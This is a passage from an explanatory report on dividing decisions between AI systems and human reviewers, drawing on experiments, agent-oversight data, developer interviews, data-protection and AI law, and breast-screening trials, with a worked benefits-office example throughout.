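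The two readers have seen the same statement, so the chance that the tenant is wrong is still 80 per cent. If they had seen two separate pieces of evidence, the odds against the tenant would be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. Confusing the two can change the decision. Suppose, as before, that a wrongful refusal loses £900 and a wrongful payment loses £100. A reviewer who believes the chance is 94 per cent will expect to lose about £53 by refusing and £94 by paying, so she will refuse. At the true 80 per cent, refusing loses £180 on average and paying loses £80, so paying is the better choice.

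Giving the system too little weight would lower her confidence again, but only by luck to the right level. It would be better to have her spend her time on evidence the system doesn't have. Calling the tenant's brother would give her a second piece of evidence, while rereading the statement mostly wouldn't. This difference is also the most natural explanation for the radiology result, in which the extra context helped and the extra opinion did not.

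### Which cases to share at all

Agarwal and colleagues concluded from the radiology experiment that a designer should give each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help, unless people can learn to combine the evidence properly. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) turned that conclusion into a method and tested it on fact-checking. Online participants judged whether statements were true, with predictions from GPT-4o, then a leading model.

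The method needs one measurement, V(*x*), which is how often people are right when shown the AI's estimate, *x*, of the probability that a statement is true. If the AI decided alone, it would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer automates the decision wherever that figure is above V(*x*) and sends the rest to people. In an invented example, people who see "95 per cent" are right only 88 per cent of the time, so the AI should decide those cases. If people who see "55 per cent" are right 70 per cent of the time, they should decide, because the AI alone would be right only 55 per cent of the time.

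The researchers measured V in one stage, used it to predict how five arrangements would perform, and then ran all five. The predictions came within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The best arrangement automated decisions on the statements where the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people along with the AI's estimate. Leaving out the estimate made no detectable difference. Nearly all of the value came from dividing the statements between people and the AI.

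The experiment also revised the earlier explanation of why people underuse predictions. The radiology study attributed this to too little confidence in the AI, but in fact-checking, people gave the AI's estimates about the right weight and were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI seemed sure, though this did little harm to the quality of their judgement. So a person can show both automation bias and automation neglect on the same case, by looking less carefully because the AI is confident and then trusting their own quick judgement too much.

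In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. The best arrangement would still send a substantial though much smaller share of statements to people, but it would be hardly more accurate than leaving everything to the software. This projection assumes that people would respond to a given percentage from the new model as they did to the same percentage from the old one.

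Applying this result to benefits claims would be risky. The participants were not trained fact-checkers, and a reviewer who can telephone a tenant is better placed than they were to add useful information. The office can more safely use the study's method, recording how often its own reviewers are right at each level of the system's stated confidence.

Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for a division of roles in medicine too, according to *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America. They think the evidence supports neither full automation nor constant assistance, although Topol adds that it is too early for a definitive assessment. Rajpurkar worked on the radiology experiment, so their argument does not independently confirm it.

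### How well the remedies work

An office may have to keep people and software on the same case anyway, because the law requires it or the public expects it. Designers have several ideas for improving this arrangement.

In the meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to them. Explanations are the most popular option, and are meant to help reviewers spot bad reasoning by the system. The meta-analysis compared different experiments, so other differences among them could be hiding an effect. Still, if explanations worked well in most settings, a hundred experiments would probably show more sign of it.

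Delaying the advice is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people stay close to the first answer they see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people agreed with an AI system more readily if they saw its decision before forming their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported that "cognitive forcing", which includes making people decide first, can reduce overreliance on AI. Decisions may not improve, however, because a reviewer who relies less on the system may also reject good advice.

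In the fact-checking experiment, researchers calculated how accurate an ideal program would be if it combined each person's own assessment with the AI's prediction. By that standard, at least 7.7 per cent of the mistakes people made with AI help came from combining the two badly. But once the software was allowed to settle the cases it was confident about, collecting people's own assessments added almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that people might exaggerate their views if they knew a program would weigh them.

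In the benefits office, deciding first would help only if reviewers handled disagreements well. If the errors are unrelated, a reviewer and the system will disagree on about 50 of the 200 claims in band C. She will be right on 37 of those and the system on 13. If she gave way on half of them at random, she would correct 6 or 7 of her own mistakes but adopt 18 of the system's. If she spent three minutes on each disagreement, the 150 minutes would displace about 12 reviews and let another 1.5 errors through. She would therefore have to correct at least two more mistakes a day than she introduced. That seems achievable if the system points to a payslip she has missed, but unlikely if it shows her only the opposite answer.

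A designer could also warn the reviewer only when the system is likely to be wrong. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, mention work by DiSorbo and colleagues on using warnings and endorsements this way. The fact-checking experiment included a similar signal with three levels, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true". When people had to decide every statement, they did about as well with this signal as with the exact probability, and clearly worse with no signal. But the signal accompanied every statement, so the experiment did not show whether people relax when a warning is absent.

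A warning good enough to direct a reviewer's attention is usually also good enough to select the cases she reviews. Suppose the system could flag 50 of the 500 claims in band B, and those 50 included 15 of the band's 30 errors. Reviewing them would take 600 minutes. If reviewers kept their usual error rate of 5 per cent, they would avoid 12 or 13 errors, while the same time spent on band C avoids 6. The office would do better to refer only the flagged claims than to have reviewers check all 500 with warnings on 50 of them.

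### Agents that take many small steps

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions on one task, and each could go wrong. Suppose the benefits office uses an agent to recover overpayments. For each tenant, the agent takes 40 steps to open accounts, recalculate awards, draft letters and set up repayments. A reviewer who checked each step separately for 30 seconds would spend 20 minutes, longer than a careful review of a whole claim takes, and might still not ask whether the tenant owed the money.

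People who use coding agents were the first to face this problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how they deal with it, using Claude Code records from late 2025 and early 2026, when the program still asked permission by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent among users with about 10 sessions.

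Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Newcomers approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. The company concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells the product these rules would slow down, but people with no stake in it have also criticised constant approval.

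The figures can also be interpreted less favorably. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes them to show that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and these users do leave about 91 in 100 turns alone. Part of the rise in interruptions may also occur because users who have turned off approvals can no longer object by refusing a request. They have to interrupt instead, so the same objection is counted as an interruption rather than a refusal.

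The experienced users are also unusual. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Someone who found the agent untrustworthy would probably have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop may well be an improvement, since a better agent needs less correcting. But if either more or fewer interventions can be a sign of good oversight, counting them doesn't show how good the oversight is.

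The reasons for interrupting are more informative. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already got enough help (7 per cent), wanted to take the next step themselves (7 per cent) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5 per cent). Perhaps a third of interruptions were meant to get the work right, and nobody knows how many of those prevented serious harm.

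The records also leave out the errors that nobody interrupted. Two users could each stop 9 turns in 100 while their agents each make 10 serious mistakes. One user might catch eight of the mistakes, while the other catches one and interrupts eight times because the agent is slow. To tell these users apart, someone would have to know about all 20 mistakes, for instance by planting them, as Anthropic later did with its 1,053 testers. But those testers were answering permission requests, so their poor result doesn't establish how well experienced users do when they watch and interrupt.

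### What developers say they do

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, and its account of monitoring does not quite match Anthropic's. The developers rarely watched their agents at work, and when they did, they mostly glanced at the log. They noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run, which might explain why so many interruptions in Anthropic's data were about slowness. Some also found that correcting an agent partway through a run seldom worked, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again.

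The developers did most of their work before and after the run. They wrote standing instructions and lists of things the agent must never delete, worked out a plan with it, and broke the work into small pieces. The agent finished each piece quickly and they could check the result, so they had less need to watch it. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system. For prototypes, several let the agent work freely.

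Reading somebody else's code is slow, however, and every correction can change other parts of the program and require a fresh reading. The developers had therefore adopted shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- In an unfamiliar programming language or library, they trusted the agent.

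Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and nobody could supervise a fast agent without some of them. But several repeat the mistake with the bank statement. If an agent misunderstands the task and then writes both the code and the tests, the tests may pass because they contain the same misunderstanding. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Their agreement is good evidence only to the extent that the agents tend to make different mistakes.

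Skimming is also likely to work worst where the developer knows least, which is where the fourth shortcut applies. Wrong code may look ordinary to an experienced programmer in a language he learned last month, even though he can see at a glance when a function is out of place in a language he uses every day.

Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked for the same company as the researchers, and all 17 described their own habits. They gave their agents fairly small tasks, so people who leave an agent running for hours may have to watch more closely. Neither interviews nor usage records can show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

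### Whether overseeing wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at overseeing them. An overseer needs attention, knowledge of the task and a grasp of what the agent is doing, and they argue that present designs make heavy demands on all three. A user has to do her own work, approve actions and foresee their consequences at the same time, while the agent produces text faster than she can read it. As she hands over more of the work, she practises less and understands less of what comes back. If developers then train new agents on approvals she gave without paying attention, the training could reward poor work.

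They want developers to add friction at well-chosen moments and to design screens that help a person recover her sense of what is going on. They also want employers to rotate staff, preserve their skills and teach them to recognise fatigue.

The first half of this argument is convincing. Few people could read everything an agent produces, and the interviews contain good examples of how they cope. There is less evidence that oversight itself causes a lasting decline. That claim comes from a position paper with no new measurements, which draws on earlier research on automation and on studies of skill loss like the disputed one in colonoscopy. The interviews add little support because they did not follow anyone over time. Samir Passi is also an author of both papers, so they are not independent views.

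Anthropic and its critics agree that asking a person to approve every action is a poor safeguard. They disagree about what experienced users do instead when they stop approving each action. Anthropic thinks these users have learned when to step in, while Mitchell and colleagues would probably say they have stopped looking. Usage records fit both interpretations. A study that followed the same users for a year, with a known set of serious errors, would show whether they catch more or fewer of those errors as they gain experience.

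Anthropic also warns that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run and test it before release, which they can't do with a letter demanding money from a tenant. In Anthropic's sample of actions by agents across many customers, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An AI model made this estimate from the records, and nearly half of the actions were software work, but the figure suggests requiring approval just before an irreversible action. The overpayments agent could do its first 39 steps unsupervised, within limits the office has set in advance, and stop before it sends the letter. The reviewer would then have twelve minutes to decide only whether the tenant owes the money, with the payslips and the calculation in front of her.

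## Settle who holds authority and who answers for errors

An office can give a reviewer the final say on whether a tenant must repay money, but if she approves every letter because she has no time to open the calculation, the software is in practice making the decisions that carry her name. The designer has to settle who has the right to decide and then make sure that person can exercise that right. Error rates help with both tasks, but they aren't enough.

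### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior with formal authority can always reject a subordinate's proposal. But if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, the superior will usually do better to approve it, because she might choose something worse herself. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

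A superior with too many matters to look into loses control in this way whether she wants to or not. If the benefits office required its eight reviewers to approve all 2,000 daily claims, they would have formal authority over every claim but real authority over only the 200 or so they had time to examine. The system would in effect decide the other 1,800.

Aghion and Tirole nevertheless see an advantage in overload. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, so a boss who is too busy to interfere gets more initiative from her staff. They argue that, in a sense, the best organisations are always overloaded. A program doesn't offer this advantage, because it runs the same checks however likely it is to be overruled. The office would lose control of 1,800 claims without getting any more initiative.

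### Why the more accurate decider may be the wrong choice

When software does part of the work, people may show less initiative. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the same model to an organisation that must give the final decision to either an AI system or a member of staff. The AI finds either the best option or nothing. The person can also find the best option, but only with effort. Whichever of them lacks authority reports any finding to the other, who uses it if their own search has failed. The AI always picks the best option for the organisation, while the person picks the one she prefers, which may be somewhat worse for the organisation.

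Suppose a benefits office has 100 difficult claims, each worth one point to the office if it ends in the outcome the office prefers, and the system finds the answer in 50 of them. The reviewer prefers a different outcome, perhaps because it saves paperwork, and that outcome is worth 0.9 points to the office. The office's preferred outcome gives her half as much satisfaction as her own.

How hard she looks depends on how much difference her work will make. If the system decides, her findings count only in the 50 claims where it found nothing. Under one of the paper's effort formulas, she then finds the answer half the time. The office gets 50 points from the system's claims and 50 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 22.5 from hers, or 72.5 in total.

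If she decides, her findings count in every claim, and by the same formula she finds the answer in 75 of every 100 claims. The office gets 75 × 0.9 = 67.5 points from those claims. She accepts the system's answer in half of the other 25, which adds 12.5 points and makes 80. The office prefers the system's choices but does better with the reviewer in charge, only because she works harder. If she worked equally hard under both arrangements, the office would get about 84 points with the system in charge.

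| Claims in which the system finds the answer | Reviewer's success rate if the system decides | Points | Reviewer's success rate if she decides | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70% | 74 | 85% | 81 |
| 50 | 50% | 72.5 | 75% | 80 |
| 95 | 5% | 95 | 53% | 92 |

A system that finds 30 answers serves the office slightly better than one that finds 50, whoever decides, because the reviewer relies on it less. A system that finds 95 is good enough that it should decide. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes want to invest less in better AI. It might even choose a system whose recommendations its staff dislike, because staff will work harder to avoid accepting them.

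The result depends heavily on the effort formula. Under that formula, the reviewer in this example would find all 100 answers without a system, which no real reviewer could do. The office would then get 90 points, more than it gets with any system that finds fewer than about 89. The paper also contains no data, and the fact-checking experiment in the previous section offers only partial support, because people's judgement hardly suffered when they put in less effort.

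Using a worse system on purpose would also make tenants bear its extra errors to keep reviewers alert. Dividing the claims is a better way to keep them alert. If the system settles band A alone and the reviewer decides band C, she knows her work will count in every claim she opens. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does parts of their jobs. Her model does not cover pay, training or job design.

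### What the law reserves for people

The law sometimes determines who must have authority, whatever the error rates. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A public benefits office whose system settled 1,800 claims a day on its own would normally need a law authorising this, since a tenant has no contract with the office and can hardly refuse consent freely.

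Organisations can try to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the weighting of the factors secret and said that its customers made the decisions. The German court hearing the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score already counts as the decision.

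The Court reasoned in part that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains.

The judgment concerned two separate organisations, and it sets no minimum for how often a reviewer must disagree for her decisions to count as her own. An approval rate is weak evidence of careful review, so an office that wanted to show that its reviewers make the decisions themselves would do better to record what they opened and which proposals they rejected.

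The EU is revising the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member governments' position on 21 October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own. Article 22 applies as it stands until the Council and Parliament agree on a text.

The UK has moved from a general prohibition to permission with safeguards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in the UK version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations may generally make such decisions if they tell people about them, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention when asked. Tighter limits apply to sensitive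 data such as health records, which many housing claims contain. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. An official copy from January 2026 marked most of these changes as not yet in force, but Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, a legal reference page, says the new articles have replaced the old one.

The EU's AI Act (2024) classes software as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not specify how much time overseers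 need, so an office could provide all these controls and still give its reviewers only 72 seconds per claim.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

A California law on dismissal and discipline at work, signed on 30 September 2026, applies from 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. An employer who relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the result. If that person can't, or concludes that the result is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also give the employee a written notice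 that names someone to contact.

This gives the reviewer a real veto. But the law lets her corroborate a score using the same data that produced it and, as with the bank statement in the previous section, rereading the same data does not provide independent evidence. The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) adds that the law does not define "primarily", which will probably lead to lawsuits.

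*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article in The Business Times by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, describes guidance from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator. The regulator urges banks and other financial firms to match their controls to their risks and to how they use AI. It also has a more detailed framework on how to authorise and record an AI agent's actions and when to refer them to a person. Pan works for a technology vendor, but he proposes a sensible test, which is that a bank should be able to explain what risk each human checkpoint controls. He accepts that a bank may need a checkpoint for accountability even if the people there rarely intervene.

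### What a required signature achieves

Many of these rules assume that a person who takes part will catch the system's errors. Ben Green challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, while others stressed officials' discretion or required "meaningful" human input. Green argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, and that they follow bad recommendations and override good ones. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who checks it.

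Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could review both before the agency went ahead.

His view of people is probably too pessimistic as a general rule, because in the meta-analysis described earlier, combining people with AI helped on tasks where people outperformed the AI. But his proposal doesn't depend on that view. An agency with good reviewers should be able to produce the evidence, and an agency that can't produce it has no good reason to rely on its reviewers.

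The health insurer Cigna is an extreme example of nominal review. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's software flagged claims in which the test did not match an accepted diagnosis, and that its doctors then signed the rejections in batches. Company records showed that doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

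Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process helped it pay for routine tests faster, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. The review could not prevent treatment that had already happened, but a patient may still have to pay the bill.

No doctor can form a medical opinion about a patient in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors were signing rejections already determined by Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses. Most of those rejections may still have been right, if the list was sound. But appeals were unlikely to reveal many mistakes, since ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal.

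### Who gets the blame

A nominal reviewer can still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person operating an automated system may take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it.

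In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that comes from watching a car drive itself, neither of which she could have changed.

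*Algorithmic responsibility without accountability* (Besio, Fedtke and colleagues, 2025) applies Luhmann's distinction between responsibility and accountability to algorithms. In Luhmann's sense, someone takes responsibility by absorbing uncertainty, which means drawing a conclusion that others rely on. An algorithm can do this, but nobody can hold it accountable for an error. Besio and colleagues argue that algorithms therefore spread responsibility across people and technology and make it much more controversial who should answer for mistakes, which can damage trust within the organisation.

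The claim is less strange than it sounds, because in everyday English being responsible for a decision includes answering for it. In the benefits office, the system puts a tenant's income at £373, and the payments officer and the person who writes the letter both rely on that figure. If it is wrong, the office can correct the software but can't make it justify itself to a tribunal or accept a penalty. Unless the office has named someone in advance, its managers, the supplier and the reviewer can each blame the others, and the reviewer is likely to have the least power in that dispute.

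### Reasons to have a person decide anyway

Dignity is another reason, besides accuracy and blame, to want a person to decide. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, explains that Article 22 protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. On this view, a tenant who may lose her home is entitled to have another person consider her reasons, even if a program would reach the right answer slightly more often.

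This is a serious argument, but it depends on someone actually considering her reasons. A patient whose claim gets 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time is treated with no more respect than one whose claim is decided by software. A wrongful refusal also offends a tenant's dignity, so the argument is weakest where reviewers make many more errors than the system, as in band A.

A tenant also needs a way to contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result. The benefits office can still automate the first decision, but it needs someone who can see the evidence, listen to the tenant and change the outcome. Suppose the office refuses 400 claims a day, 5 per cent of those tenants appeal, and each appeal takes half an hour. The 20 appeals would take 600 minutes, displacing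 50 reviews in band C that would have caught 6 errors. On error counts alone, the appeals are worthwhile if they correct more than 6 of the 20 decisions, but an office that takes the right to contest seriously would hear them even if they corrected fewer.

But a right of appeal does little to help the other 380 tenants, some of whom will have accepted a wrongful refusal because they were ill, busy or afraid of the office. This is a good reason to have a person decide the most serious cases from the start.

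The third reason is legitimacy. When a legislature gives a power to public officials, voters can expect those officials to exercise it and explain how they did. An official can also notice that a rule produces absurd results and tell someone who can change it, whereas a program can flag only the problems it was designed to detect. Legislatures sometimes authorise automated decisions, so an official need not handle every claim, but legitimacy still requires an identifiable official to take responsibility for the rules the software applies. Such an official might have asked much earlier where Robodebt's income figures came from.

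### What to write down

For each kind of decision, the office should record who may decide, who may overrule the decision, who may stop the system, who hears an appeal and who answers for errors. It should name specific people or posts rather than "the team", so that others know whom to contact. The benefits office might start with this record.

| Decision | Decides | May overrule | May stop the system | Hears an appeal | Answers for errors |
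|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the file complete? | The system | Any reviewer | Duty manager | A reviewer | Intake manager |
| Pay or refuse a plain claim | The system, if a law allows it | Any reviewer | Duty manager | A reviewer new to the claim, then a tribunal | Head of benefits |
| Pay or refuse a referred claim | The assigned reviewer | A senior reviewer, with written reasons | Duty manager | An appeals officer, then a tribunal | The reviewer for her judgement; the head of benefits for the time and information she had |
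| Suspend payment on suspicion of fraud | A named senior reviewer | Head of benefits | Duty manager | An appeals officer, then a tribunal | Head of benefits |

A reviewer's right to overrule the system has to be easy to use. If she can approve a proposal with one click but has to fill in a ten-minute form to reject it, each rejection takes most of the time she needs to review another claim, which gives her a reason to agree with the system that is unrelated to the tenant's case.

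The duty manager needs a switch that stops the system without a call to the supplier, and written permission to use it on reasonable suspicion. She should also be able to stop only part of the system. Stopping everything would leave 1,800 claims waiting, but if she stopped only the refusals, tenants whose claims the system approves would still receive their rent money.

The person who reviews an appeal should not be the one who made the original decision or anyone who reports to them. The reviewer also needs the source documents, because a reviewer who reads only the system's summary will probably repeat any mistake the system made.

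Whoever controls the cause of an error should answer for it. A reviewer can fairly answer for ignoring the January transfer in a note she had twelve minutes to read, but not for missing a payslip that the system left out of the note. If a manager raises referrals from 200 to 300 a day without hiring more reviewers, the manager should answer for the errors that result from shorter reviews, even though a reviewer's name is on every decision.

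## Test the division and keep checking it

The benefits office has based its division on old error rates, which may not hold once the work or the claims change. Before relying on the new division, the office can test it on past cases, run it alongside the old one without acting on its results, and then use it for a random share of real cases.

### Replaying past cases

In a retrospective simulation, the designer takes past claims whose right answers the office knows, applies the new referral rule to each, and adds up the errors and the reviewers' minutes. She should use claims that the software did not learn from. She should also fix the thresholds before she starts, because otherwise she can keep adjusting them until the rule does well on those particular claims. Finally, she should replay the claims day by day, because a rule that averages 200 referrals a day may send 260 on some days.

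Research on dividing breast screening between software and radiologists began this way. In 2020 Karin Dembrower and colleagues applied an AI system's risk scores to past X-rays from over 7,000 Swedish women. Ridley's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* reports that the scores could have more than halved radiologists' workload and picked out some cancers that doctors found only later. Christian Leibig and colleagues simulated an arrangement closer to referral, in which software decided the X-rays it was confident about and radiologists read the rest. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that this combination did better than software or radiologists alone.

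Eisemann and colleagues also point out that when the software in these simulations flags an X-ray that radiologists had cleared, researchers often can't tell whether it was right, because nobody examined the woman further at the time. The benefits office has the same difficulty with old refusals that nobody appealed. A replay also uses decisions people made under the old arrangement, so it can't show what they would do with a risk score in front of them.

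### Running beside the existing process

In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the software processes real cases as they arrive, but staff decide as before, without seeing its output. *The silent trial* describes a silent run of a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. On earlier data the model had an AUC of 0.90, meaning it would rank a random infant with an obstruction above a random infant without one 90 per cent of the time. In the silent run its AUC was 0.50, no better than tossing a coin. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format differed from the earlier data. After they corrected for this, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two more silent datasets.

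Smaller changes can also upset a division. Researchers tested Google's breast screening software on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the live data differed enough from the old data that the thresholds needed resetting. In the benefits office, a threshold that referred 200 claims a day in the replay might refer 300 in practice.

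*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, notes a lack of formal guidance on silent evaluation, so an office has to set the evaluation's length and pass mark itself. Five working days would give it 10,000 claims, which is plenty for counting referrals, but it can't measure errors until somebody establishes the right answers.

A cautious next step is to let the software add reviews without removing any. In the British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, radiologists read every X-ray without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the software would have recalled, senior colleagues checked her X-rays. An office can do this only while it has reviewers to spare, and it won't learn what happens when the software replaces some of their reviews.

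### A randomised trial in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested one such division in ordinary breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. From April 2021 to December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading without AI.

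Radiologists reading the AI group's mammograms could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were told to look at only after reading the image themselves. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so nobody could choose the easier group.

The first four rows below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the last two from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

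| | With AI (53,043 women) | Standard (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

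Radiologists using AI did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51), with almost no increase in false alarms. The AI's scores were a good guide to which mammograms needed a second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues analysed the first 80,000 women in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, the 7 per cent of mammograms that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers found, while the 30,464 that scored 7 or less contained six.

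The main test was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. The researchers had decided in advance that the new arrangement would pass if it led to at most 20 per cent more. The trial found 12 per cent fewer, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The arrangement passed narrowly because the top of that interval was just under the limit, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

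The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Some of the other 65 were probably cancers that the next screening would have caught, and some may never have harmed anyone. All 65 count as successes in the 80.5 per cent figure. In situ cancers are those that have not spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of these, but among invasive cancers the largest increase was in the lowest grade. Later rounds of screening should show how many of these early finds were useful.

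The trial also tested several changes at once. Radiologists saw both the scores and the marks, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from assigning second readers well rather than from the marks. The trial took place in one region with one make of X-ray machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. The researchers counted readings but did not time them, so the saving in hours is an estimate.

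Other divisions of the same work have had different results. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* describes how researchers in Córdoba used 15,987 past examinations to simulate an arrangement in which nobody reads the least suspicious images. In a later trial of such an arrangement, radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. Detection rose by 15 per cent, but recalls rose by nearly as much, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, calculates an average across three other trials, including MASAI, but advises against using it because the trials addressed different questions. The British health service is running its own trial with nearly 700,000 women, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted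 NHS breast screening trial*.

### When radiologists choose for themselves

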